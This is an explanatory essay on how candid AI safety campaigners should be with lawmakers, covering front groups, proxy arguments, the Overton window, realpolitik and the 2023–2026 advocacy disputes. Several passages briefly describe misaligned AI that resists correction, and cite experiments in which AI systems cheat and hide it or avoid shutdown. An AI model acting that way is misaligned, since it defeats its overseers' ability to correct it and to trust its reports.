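# Realpolitik and candid argument in campaigns for AI safety regulation

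## What the dispute is about

Some people want governments to regulate artificial intelligence because they fear a catastrophe, but they disagree about how candid to be when campaigning for regulation. Some think advocates should tell lawmakers and the public what they really fear and want done. Others choose the arguments, requests and partners most likely to get a law passed. Both camps largely agree about the danger, so the dispute is more about politics and honesty than about technology.

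### One meeting, five statements

An advocate asks a state legislator to vote for a bill that would require AI companies to file yearly safety reports. She thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few decades, and she would prefer that governments stop the most advanced development altogether. She also worries, though less, that a chatbot might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Some of her colleagues claim that the bill would protect jobs in the legislator's district. She doesn't believe this, because reporting on safety tests wouldn't protect anyone's job.

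Here are five things she might do, from the most open to the least:

1. She gives her full view. "I think these companies are on course to build something that kills us all, and I want an international halt. This bill is far less than that, but it would help."
2. She talks about biological weapons and adds that she has a larger worry, which she will gladly explain. If he asks, she tells him.
3. She talks about biological weapons and nothing else. If he asks what else troubles her, she changes the subject.
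4. She tells him that the bill will protect jobs in his district.
5. She says nothing in her own name. A group called, say, Parents for Safe Technology writes to him. She runs it, a donor who fears extinction pays for it, and the letter mentions neither of them.

Candour means telling an audience which policy one actually wants and the main reason for wanting it. An advocate who warns of extinction but lets a legislator think that yearly reports would satisfy her is candid about her reason but not about her aim. A candid advocate can still back a small bill. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) suggests that a speaker tell a senator that he need not agree, say plainly what she thinks the evidence shows, and offer to work with him meanwhile wherever their interests overlap. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit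 that has long warned about advanced AI, is asking speakers to be plain about what they believe, not to sound rude or overconfident.

Sincere reframing means leading with a reason one holds but does not rank first, without hiding the main reason. For example, an advocate might talk to a legislator about biological weapons while offering to discuss a larger worry. The legislator may never take up the offer, and people disagree about how much the offer matters in that case.

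Without the offer, the same talk may turn biological weapons into a proxy issue, a concern campaigned on mainly because it serves another, unstated aim. This is the case if she chose them chiefly because a law against AI-assisted weapons would also slow the companies down, and doesn't say so. Everything she says may still be true. Soares includes almost exactly this pitch in his list of cowardly statements, but only for a speaker who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. A biosecurity specialist who fears engineered pandemics above all could use the same words candidly. A transcript of the meeting therefore wouldn't show whether the speaker was concealing her aim. That depends on what she believes, which outsiders seldom know, so the charge of concealment is easy to make and hard to answer.

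The claim about jobs is insincere. The parents' group is a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent while serving an undisclosed sponsor. Even if every argument in its letter were good, the legislator would be wrong about who was making them.

Strategic messaging means choosing what to say by its expected political effect. Any of the five options could be chosen this way, including stating the full view. MIRI explains in its 2024 communications strategy that it considered the alternatives and chose to speak bluntly because it thinks bluntness has the best chance of success. An advocate can therefore be candid on principle, as a tactic, or both, and the difference shows only when she comes to believe that candour is losing votes.

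The advocate usually hesitates to give her full view because of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians think they can support without losing standing. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. The centre illustrates it with education policies ranging from no government involvement to compulsory federal schooling. Hardly any politician endorses either extreme, and the debate is about the policies in between. If the advocate asks for an international halt, which lies outside the window, politicians may also stop listening to her about yearly reports, which lie inside it.

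The model itself doesn't include that inference, though. The Mackinac Center holds that politicians mostly follow the window and only rarely move it, and that it moves mainly because society's beliefs slowly change. A reader could conclude either that she should ask only for what fits in the window or that somebody has to argue in public for what doesn't fit yet. MIRI takes the second view to its limit and wants to shatter the window, not shift it. The Mackinac Center also grants that falsehoods can move the window, citing the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it calls deliberate deception wrong.

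### The danger the advocate has in mind

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who hold this concern argue that companies train AI systems without a reliable way to set, or even check, the goals the systems end up pursuing. A misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could have reason to resist correction. If it were also much better than people at planning, research and persuasion, they might be unable to stop it. Some add that an AI capable of AI research could speed up the development of its successors, leaving little time to react.

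Nobody can measure how likely all this is, and the estimates are personal judgements that vary widely. MIRI believes that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development (work on the most capable systems) will prevent the destruction of humanity, although it hopes that people will build such systems once they know how to do so safely. Soares describes insiders arguing over whether the chance of AI killing everyone is above 90 percent or "only" about 25, and a reader replying to his essay recalled a sceptic's figure of roughly 1 percent. These differences matter to the dispute about honesty, because someone who speaks only of biological weapons leaves out nearly everything she thinks if her estimate is 90 percent, but perhaps rather little if it is 1 percent.

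### Where "realpolitik" comes from

August Ludwig von Rochau, a German liberal, coined the word "Realpolitik" five years after the failure of the 1848 revolution, which he had supported. *Foundations of Realpolitik* compares the law of the strong in politics to the law of gravity in the physical world. Law can rule, he argued, only when it has power. He thought liberals had been right to reject the old doctrine that might makes right, but had then overlooked might itself. They drew up constitutions and agreements with no force behind them, and rulers honoured these only for as long as they pleased.

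Rochau counts many things as power. He puts soldiers and officials first, but also includes wealth, custom, prejudice, the press, party spirit, public opinion and stupidity. He includes lies too, since they can grow strong enough that a government has to reckon with them, but he does not advise telling them. He writes that politics keeps its moral duties until they become impossible to fulfil. His examples are of weak states: one in financial trouble that borrows from usurers, and one that makes peace with a bandit chief because it cannot defeat him.

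Others later gave the term its darker sense. Robert Ledger's *Book Review* (2016) of John Bew's history of the term traces how the nationalist historian Heinrich von Treitschke and others turned realpolitik into a name for the pursuit of power without values, and how English speakers came to link it with Henry Kissinger. Rochau himself thought short-term goals and higher aims were compatible. Ledger's example of realpolitik in that original spirit is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War compromise whose human rights provisions some people credit with helping the popular movements that arose in the communist bloc a decade later.

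In a campaign for AI regulation, realpolitik means judging a message by the results it gets, given who holds power now. The advocate would ask who can kill the bill (the companies' lobbyists, a committee chair, a governor with a veto) and what would influence each of them. This standard doesn't require lying. If the legislator is likely to discover who runs the parents' group, and would then distrust every later request from anyone worried about AI, that is a purely practical reason not to send the letter. The standard is less helpful for deciding whether the advocate may mislead him when he would never find out.

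### A short chronology

Before 2023 the people most worried about AI did little public campaigning. They worked mainly on technical research, above all on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how people in the field took on the enormous difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm, but their usual first answer to the idea of slowing AI down was "of course not", and they then dropped the subject. Holly Elmore, who left a think tank to campaign for an indefinite global pause, recalls in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that people said they held back because the public would not understand and politicians would think they were crazy. If that is right, the field's early reticence rested on a political prediction that hardly anyone had tested.

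OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023, thousands of business and AI leaders signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No pause followed, but one signatory, Olle Häggström, told Analytics India Magazine that the letter had achieved its purpose by putting the risk on the public agenda. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it.

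Requests soon became more modest, or at least more varied. By September Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, was calling a planned British summit the best bet for slowing AI down. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) describes this as a subtle reframing of his original goal. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that the summit took place in November and that Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Some advocates supported responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to adding safeguards as its models reach stated levels of capability. That autumn two campaigners for a halt, Leahy and Gabe (who signs with only his first name), said that colleagues who endorsed such policies while privately wanting a halt were lying to the public.

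MIRI changed course in the same period, after concluding that researchers were unlikely to solve alignment in time and that ChatGPT had widened what policymakers were willing to discuss. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* names broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. MIRI hoped for an intergovernmental agreement to stop frontier development for a very long time.

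Most of the fighting over AI legislation in America took place in the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Soares describes as roughly a requirement to file annual safety reports, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado and New York did enact AI laws, as did California on a later attempt. In 2025 Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the blunt case to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

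In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demonstrate against the race between AI companies. By then the issue had also attracted large sums of money. Leicht's *The Flood* warns that much more funding was about to reach Washington's handful of AI safety advocacy groups, where one narrow school of tactical thinking dominated, so a few people's judgement about what lawmakers were willing to hear would have great influence. Shortly before the November congressional elections, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two rival networks, one for stricter rules and one for lighter ones, spent more than $110 million between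 them.

### Three positions

Advocates of candour, including Soares, MIRI, and Leahy and Gabe, argue that people who fear extinction should say so and ask for what they want, because hiding their views is wrong or because no weaker message will produce strong enough laws.

Some people argue that campaigners should choose messages by their effect. They think a movement with little power should make requests and arguments that lawmakers can accept now, and build influence from there. MIRI says well-wishers urged it to do this by staying inside the Overton window and saving its credibility. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, makes a similar case for working with money and power.

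Supporters of alliances argue that people who want the same rule for different reasons should campaign for it together. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. Such a base is hard to build. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) find that the perceived conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", roughly between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe, still affects how much the two sides trust each other and work together. In the legislator's office, an alliance might mean that the advocate brings a union organiser, who makes the argument about jobs and believes it. Supporters of alliances disagree about whether the advocate must still mention her own reason.

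## The case for stating one's real reasons

Advocates of candour think it is wrong to hide one's main reason, but most of their argument is practical. They predict that concealment makes candour harder for everyone else, that listeners notice when a request is too mild for the danger, that people learn to dismiss a speaker who is embarrassed, and that campaigners end up believing their own pitch. These predictions could be true even if silence isn't lying.

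### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit headed by the researcher Paul Christiano, promoted responsible scaling policies, which let companies keep building more capable models as long as their safeguards keep up. ARC presented these policies as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then used the idea to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

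Connor Leahy and Gabe (Gabriel Alfour) answered in the post "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had been discussing a halt with researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing that stopping progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can) would be best but won't happen, so advocates should press for something feasible. To protect their standing, these advocates keep quiet about wanting a halt, while taking care to say nothing false. Leahy and Alfour thought this had turned people who privately wanted a halt into public supporters of further scaling, and they called Christiano's "the loudest silence" of all.

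Christiano replied to Leahy and Gabe's post that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. The week before, he had written a short essay on scaling policies, regulation and pauses. He often said that catastrophe would be less likely if the world built AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult and would probably require clearer evidence of risk. He had been open about the danger. That autumn a campaign group, ControlAI, had a truck circling London's Parliament Square with a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and the overall chance of doom at 50 percent. Leahy and Gabe doubted his candour about his aim, suspecting that he wanted companies to stop now but was backing something weaker.

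Leahy and Gabe claimed that many in the field privately agreed that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher on friendly terms with many of the groups under attack, replied that many of the accused didn't believe this, because they expected other policies to bring the risk below 10 percent. He put the risk of doom at roughly 35 percent himself, but thought that well-designed scaling policies, if a regulator made them compulsory, could cut it to under 5 percent, partly by stopping development where necessary.

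Greenblatt also objected that "pause" could mean several things. If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, capabilities may jump when training resumes. He preferred a halt to hardware production, though he thought this would be extremely hard to achieve. By this reasoning, people who won't say "stop everything" may be unsure which kind of stop would help.

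Another commenter pointed out that ARC's talk of a middle ground implied that a pause wasn't worth discussing, although ARC had given no argument against one. Greenblatt partly agreed, saying that ARC should have said its conclusion wasn't obvious, and that withholding true statements to stay respectable and gain power was "sketchy". A writer who had published an essay on scaling policies volunteered that they would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years. This is close to the private wish that Leahy and Gabe had described, but the writer had already praised pause advocacy in the essay's first sentence.

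One of Christiano's colleagues at ARC objected to the accusation itself, arguing that if you treat what someone says as a calculated move in a hidden plan, you can't take any of it at face value, and discussion ends. The colleague thought nobody should allege bad faith without very strong evidence, and found little in Leahy and Gabe's post, which relies mostly on conversations with unnamed people. The objection is awkward for a campaign for honesty, because Christiano can't clear himself by denying concealment to readers who already suspect him of it. Alfour's follow-up, *on lies and liars*, responds to a different objection, that lies of omission are not lies.

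### What reticence costs other people

Suppose ten researchers privately want a halt and one of them tells a legislator so. The legislator checks with the other nine, who say only that they support safety reports, and concludes that the first is an eccentric. If all ten had told him they wanted a halt, he would have heard something like a professional consensus. Leahy and Gabe call this reticence "defecting" because each of the nine protects her own standing at the expense of the one who spoke. They also say that people who feel trapped by the Overton window are themselves creating it.

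Leahy and Gabe proposed that people speak out together. They imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the field, announcing that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the message, followed by company leaders who agreed. Leahy and Gabe accepted that people who become publicly honest will suffer for it in the short term.

The size of the effect depends on how many of the nine really want a halt, which Greenblatt disputed. Leahy and Gabe say that people told them many times they were a minority voice, and that companies racing to build AGI used this against them. Another commenter recalled that just before the March 2023 pause letter, one of the most senior people in AI governance called it stupid and predicted it would make later policy work much harder. Such testimony shows that insiders discouraged one another from speaking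 out, but not that those discouraged were a majority.

A more revealing exchange took place two years later in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. A participant who put the chance of doom nearer 25 percent than 90 said they couldn't honestly call for the whole enterprise to stop, because a badly designed stop might make many outcomes worse. They compared such a call to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that many insiders do wish AI development would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. The first participant admitted to sometimes doing this, and resolved to say more consistently that they wished people just wouldn't build it. So at least one person had an honest reason for being vague but had still left out something a listener would want to know.

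Some critics thought the effect was the opposite of what Leahy and Gabe claimed. One argued that the AI safety community had made their work far easier, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the danger. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their chiefs might have dismissed the subject as science fiction. Others replied that prominent AI scientists already knew the arguments and would have been alarmed by impressive systems no matter who built them. Both effects could be real. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone makes the fear respectable, but if he adds that his company can proceed responsibly, he makes the call for a halt look extreme.

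### Small requests and large dangers

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that when someone who believes AI is about to kill everyone asks for an annual report, listeners notice the mismatch and look for another motive. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. His evidence is that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to established companies, and never as a response to a threat of extinction. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, concluded from its defeat that it should have been milder still. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views, so it doesn't show which is right. Cruz's complaint about China would also apply more strongly to a halt than to a report.

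Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the whole movement, is a better example of a listener who noticed. His Palladium essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that piling regulations on AI companies to "buy time" wouldn't make a good outcome more likely even if every technical fear were correct, because nobody has explained why society would handle AI better later. Many advocates would reply that they want the time for alignment research, which he barely considers. He remarks that delay does make sense for people who plan to take power themselves and need longer to do it, which is the kind of suspicion Soares predicts.

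Landau-Taylor is kinder to the most extreme proposal. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt until people have engineered humans intelligent enough to build superintelligence without fatal mistakes. Landau-Taylor considers this a bad plan with absurd premises, but says that it at least follows from them. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the plan for enhanced humans is "not being emphasized very hard in current messaging". So even the bluntest campaigners choose which parts of their plans to emphasize. Yudkowsky discusses this part publicly, so he isn't concealing it, but someone who hears only the call for a halt doesn't know how he hopes the halt will end.

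Soares also objects that a substitute concern may not be more persuasive than the real one. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The most they would say was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could begin within three years. This is only one dinner, and Soares can't share all the details. People have also suggested to him that such officials only say what they think their supporters want to hear.

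An organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI, a grassroots group, once expected people to join over other issues and later come to worry about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and then accept the moral case. In a comment on Soares's essay, the organiser reported that this approach had failed. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The organiser now wants to lead with the risk of extinction in everything, including protests about narrower matters such as Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, but still doesn't know why the earlier efforts failed. Perhaps artists dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with a pause.

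Soares adds that an advocate who talks only about biological weapons this year will have to come back next year and explain that everyone is going to die, and he expects the official to be exasperated. A comment on Leahy and Gabe's post imagines a harsher version of that conversation, in which an AI causes a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, the people who feared it say they knew this would happen, and the government asks why they never told it.

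### Embarrassment, courage and rudeness

A speaker can state her real fear and still undermine it by the way she speaks. Soares argues that people are very good at picking up social cues, so a listener who hears her mumble about extinction as though ashamed concludes that the belief is shameful. He also thinks many advocates expect to feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus, and wrongly infer from this that their listeners would take it badly.

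The courage Soares recommends is in what a speaker says, so someone polite and tentative can show it. His example of a courageous statement begins "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" and goes on to tell listeners that this is their most likely cause of death. In his cowardly example, a speaker who privately thinks the danger is substantial begins "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" and asks for attention because the consequences would be huge. Soares also describes a hypothetical AI developer who says that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next guy. Soares considers this statement courageous, though he finds the developer's action a bit cowardly. One reader noticed that the courageous examples are in the first person and leave listeners free to disagree, while several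 of the cowardly ones tell listeners what they ought to agree with or care about.

Soares originally advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that a speaker shouldn't seem ashamed but thought this wording led to a different mistake. In his reply to Soares, he distinguished claims that an audience already accepts from those it rejects, doubts or has never considered. If you treat a contested claim as obvious, your listener may wonder whether you think he's an idiot or whether you're an ideologue. The listener also loses his natural opening to say that the claim isn't obvious to him and ask why you believe it. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept. It is easier to believe that AI is a huge deal, for example, than that an AI might want to take our stuff. He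 admitted that he had made this mistake himself in a talk meant to invite objections, which a blogger criticised for treating strange beliefs as obvious.

Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty, and he changed the sentence. He had mainly meant that insiders get lost in their own disputes. When an official asks how bad things look, they waver between 25 and 90 percent and convey only that they are unsure, even though nearly all of them would agree that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris was sceptical that this happens much, and said he knew of nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason.

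The evidence that embarrassment does harm is all anecdotal. One commenter on Soares's essay wrote that raising AI dangers in an ashamed way had rarely gone well, and that people had told them they sounded like a smart aleck rather than someone who was worried. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because speakers also become hesitant when they sense that a listener is hostile. Soares reasonably says that candour delivered with obvious shame is a poor test of candour, but this lets him excuse any failure by blaming the speaker's manner. A fair test would have someone judge the speaker's confidence before learning how the listener reacted.

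### Believing one's own pitch

The argument about self-deception is that advocates can come to believe their own strategic messaging. Suppose an advocate finds that lawmakers like to hear that yearly reports would make AI safe. She doesn't quite believe it at first, but she keeps repeating it in meetings and eventually stops looking for objections, because a good one would spoil her best line. New colleagues who have heard only the public version assume it is the field's considered view. Nobody has set out to deceive anyone, and some people in the AI safety community think this happens there more often than planned deception.

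If they are right, an accusation of lying will usually fail, since the accused can sincerely deny it. The usual defence of strategic messaging is that an advocate can say what is useful now and reveal her real aim when the time is right, but on their account she may no longer have that aim by then.

Leahy and Gabe report that when they press people who support a halt in private to do so in public, many fumble, and "not that rarely" it emerges that they want to keep racing. This is consistent with self-persuasion, but perhaps those people never wanted a halt and were only being agreeable in conversation. Another commenter, who favoured an immediate stop, thought that even very bright researchers were confused and imagined "human level" AI that wouldn't do the bad things clever humans can do. To tell self-persuasion from confusion or an honest change of mind, we would need a record of what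 people believed before they began campaigning, and nobody in these exchanges offers one. Blunt speakers face a similar temptation, because someone who has told the world that everyone will die has staked their reputation on it and may be slow to notice evidence that the odds have improved.

### The endorsements

Soares's best evidence that people are ready for blunt talk comes from the months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They sent the book out for endorsements, and Soares describes who responded:

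| Whom they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| Media personalities who don't endorse books | Many offered an interview instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, some with private praise |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one a qualified statement, one had no time |
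| People with a remote personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry | Almost all took the issue seriously, and most endorsed the book |

The security professionals are the most impressive group, since they have no obvious reason to flatter two authors who want to stop an industry. But there are only seven of them, and Soares doesn't explain how he chose them. He can't give a success rate for the last group, because the table in which he and Yudkowsky tracked their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". He recalls no failures in that group, but says he has probably forgotten a few. Someone involved with the book thought the endorsements would have been surprising even if Soares and Yudkowsky had cherry-picked them as much as they could, because endorsements like these are usually impossible to find.

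The endorsements are hard to interpret for reasons besides selection. An endorser may think a book deserves readers without supporting a worldwide halt. A retired official also risks less by endorsing it than a serving one does, and when Soares wrote, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately had been willing to do so publicly. There is also no milder book by the same authors, sent to the same people, for comparison.

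Timing also matters. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't prove it would have worked in 2023. A critic commenting on Soares's essay thought the window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the releases that startled Washington. He gave some credit to experiments in which AI systems cheat and hide it, or avoid being shut down, and to the outspoken people who had been showing these results to members of Congress. If that is right, the blunt message worked partly because technical researchers had supplied evidence for it.

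### Attention and persuasion

Alfour later designed a campaign for ControlAI that tells lawmakers directly about superintelligence and extinction. In 2026 he argued that this direct approach should work. A campaign has to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and give them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest of these steps, because politicians don't want to die either. In his view, policy organisations worry about respectability and the Overton window because they assume persuasion is the hard part. He says most of the politicians ControlAI meets have never heard that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction. He points to the more than 100 British lawmakers who have backed ControlAI's campaign.

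If Alfour is right that persuasion is easy, an advocate has no need to replace extinction with a milder topic, and doing so leaves her listener uninformed about the main danger. But persuasion may be easy only while little is at stake. A politician can sign a statement because the danger sounds plausible. To vote for a law that costs a powerful industry a great deal of money, he has to believe in the danger firmly enough to withstand the industry's lobbyists. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private already knew about the danger and had given it their attention. Alfour, who counts action among the hard steps, would say they lacked a suitable action to take. A sceptic would say they weren't yet convinced enough to face the lobbyists.

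Alfour also argues that so few people took the direct route because the AI safety community always had a respectable alternative. A technical person could join an AI company's safety team, a policy specialist could join a think tank that avoided the word "extinction", and a donor could fund either. Each choice was defensible, but together they left the public uninformed for a decade. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, so it is easier to believe than the accusation made in 2023. It is less fair to the technical researchers, though, given how much Soares relies on their experiments.

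### Whether the warnings attracted the builders

Landau-Taylor objects in Palladium that candour about AI's power has already backfired. To warn people about superintelligence, you must convince them that it is possible and immensely powerful, and some of them will then want it. Landau-Taylor argues that the leading AI companies came about this way. Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute that became MIRI, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. OpenAI's founders drew explicitly on Yudkowsky's arguments about what machine intelligence could do. Two of them, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference only months before OpenAI was founded. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, citing concerns about alignment.

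Landau-Taylor says that he and many others predicted this. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects raising awareness to have the same effect on governments. Once the US government is convinced that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he predicts, it will develop AI for the military, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a century.

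Much of this history involves more than warnings. Landau-Taylor also describes early investments, a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, and conferences where AI companies recruited young people worried about AI. The movement's message in those years was mostly that somebody should build AI carefully, which gives anyone who considers himself careful a reason to build it. Hardly anyone was then campaigning on the message that nobody should build it. Strategic messaging is open to the same objection, because an advocate who tells a defence official that AI could help design biological weapons, without mentioning the risk of losing control of it, makes AI sound like a military asset.

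It is uncertain whether officials hear a plain warning as a warning. Five national security professionals strongly praised a book that says nobody should build superintelligence, which is slight evidence against Landau-Taylor's view. An answer Vance gave in a 2025 interview supports that view. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance had understood the danger and was inclined to race anyway.

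## The case for choosing messages by their effect

Pragmatists, who choose messages by their effect, think an advocate should judge a meeting by whether it made a good law more likely. If she states her full view and the bill loses a vote as a result, they think she has kept her conscience clear but left other people worse off.

### What a short meeting allows

Suppose the legislator gives the advocate twenty minutes. To convince him that AI might kill everyone, she has to take him through the whole argument about misaligned systems and then explain how yearly safety reports would help. If she talks about biological weapons instead, she can spend most of the time on the bill, because he already believes that terrorists exist and that diseases kill people.

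OliviaJ, an advocate who had moved to Washington, gave roughly this defence of tact in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with habryka that responds to Leahy and Gabe's accusation of lying. She had worked for about half a year at Leahy's company, Conjecture, and used to make much the same complaint as he did. In Washington she found extinction hard to raise because the ideas take a long time to explain and are many steps removed from the policies she recommended. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and then turn to whatever was closest to the policy and still true, usually misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries. This approach resembles the second of the advocate's five statements.

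OliviaJ acknowledged that she had little evidence that bluntness backfires. She had heard secondhand of at least one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up extinction. Other staffers told her the subject would be poorly received, but cited no specific incident. None of this changed her mind much, because she already assumed that most people would find the subject weird. She wanted to know whether raising it might still do more good overall, perhaps by convincing one listener in ten.

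She also noticed a drawback of tact, which she called the "missing mood". Advocates usually say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that government should balance innovation with safety. They may believe every word, but they don't sound like people who think everybody might die. Officials may then mention catastrophic risk in press releases without taking it seriously enough to do anything difficult.

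Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, sympathised with people who find extinction hard to explain, because contractors and donors regularly misunderstand his own work. He was much less sympathetic to people who ask others to hide their beliefs or their ties to effective altruism, the movement through which many of them came to worry about AI. He also complained about an exchange in which a senator mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI and asked the policy researcher Jason Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny said he didn't know, which Habryka thought evasive. The answer may have been true, but Matheny had little reason to fear that the senator would find the subject strange, since the senator had raised it.

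OliviaJ settled on a fairly strict rule. People could leave out their affiliations, but they should answer honestly if asked and shouldn't ask friends to cover for them. She leaned towards allowing silence about extinction when there was too much to explain, but she disliked people speaking of "some chance of catastrophe" while privately thinking it overwhelmingly likely. Her defence of tact wouldn't justify the claim about jobs or the letter from the parents' group.

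### Whether a large request sinks a small one

Pragmatists also worry about what opponents will do with a blunt statement. Once the advocate has called for an international halt, a lobbyist can attack yearly reports without explaining what is wrong with them, by telling the legislator that they are a first step towards closing the industry and that their supporters are cranks. One defender of the field's moderate line recalled how much lying there had been in the fight over SB 1047, and expected calls for a pause to make such attacks easier. The defender thought a request for basic reporting was harder to argue against and still quite valuable, but admitted that keeping a public position separate from a real one is less truthful.

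Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should oppose calls for a pause. He thinks the idea's popularity won't last, the most likely versions would set safety back, and the demand is doing lasting damage to AI politics. The first and third points are about politics, but the second is about the policy itself. An advocate who accepts it doesn't want a pause, so she isn't hiding anything when she asks for less.

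For someone who wants a halt, the choice depends on how much better a halt would be than the smaller law. In an invented example, a reporting law has a 30 percent chance of passing if advocates ask only for that. If they also call for a halt, the law's chance falls to 20 percent, but the chance of an eventual halt rises from 1 percent to 2. Calling for a halt is then worthwhile only if a halt would do more than ten times as much good as the reporting law. MIRI, which thinks nothing short of a halt will prevent disaster, would accept that trade, but a pragmatist who thinks good regulation could remove most of the danger might not, even if they agreed on all the political probabilities.

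A strict demand can also help a mild one. California's legislature passed its consumer privacy law in about a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. Legislators had a reason to compromise because voters could have passed the stricter version without them. They don't yet face that risk with a call for a worldwide halt, so a legislator who finds it alarming can end the meeting instead of negotiating.

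### Partial laws as stepping stones

A pragmatist may want yearly reports without believing they would make AI safe, because a government office that receives reports has to hire people who can read them. Those people learn what companies test for and notice what is missing. If an accident happens, lawmakers already have experts to consult and a statute to amend. Companies that already employ staff to comply with one rule may also find the next one cheaper to follow.

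A Lawfare commentary makes a related argument in defending state bills such as SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act against critics who would prefer federal action. It concedes that these bills are imperfect, but says that rejecting them makes sense only if the critics can describe a better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it. The version on the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) website also suggests that a bill picked at random from Congress would probably be worse, because the average AI bill is so bad. Pragmatists can similarly tell people who want a halt that if nobody is about to pass one, opposing the reporting law leaves the country with neither.

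### Weber's two ethics

The pragmatists' moral argument resembles one that the sociologist Max Weber made in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Weber contrasts two principles of conduct. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction, also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends", does what is right and leaves the results to God. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of her actions.

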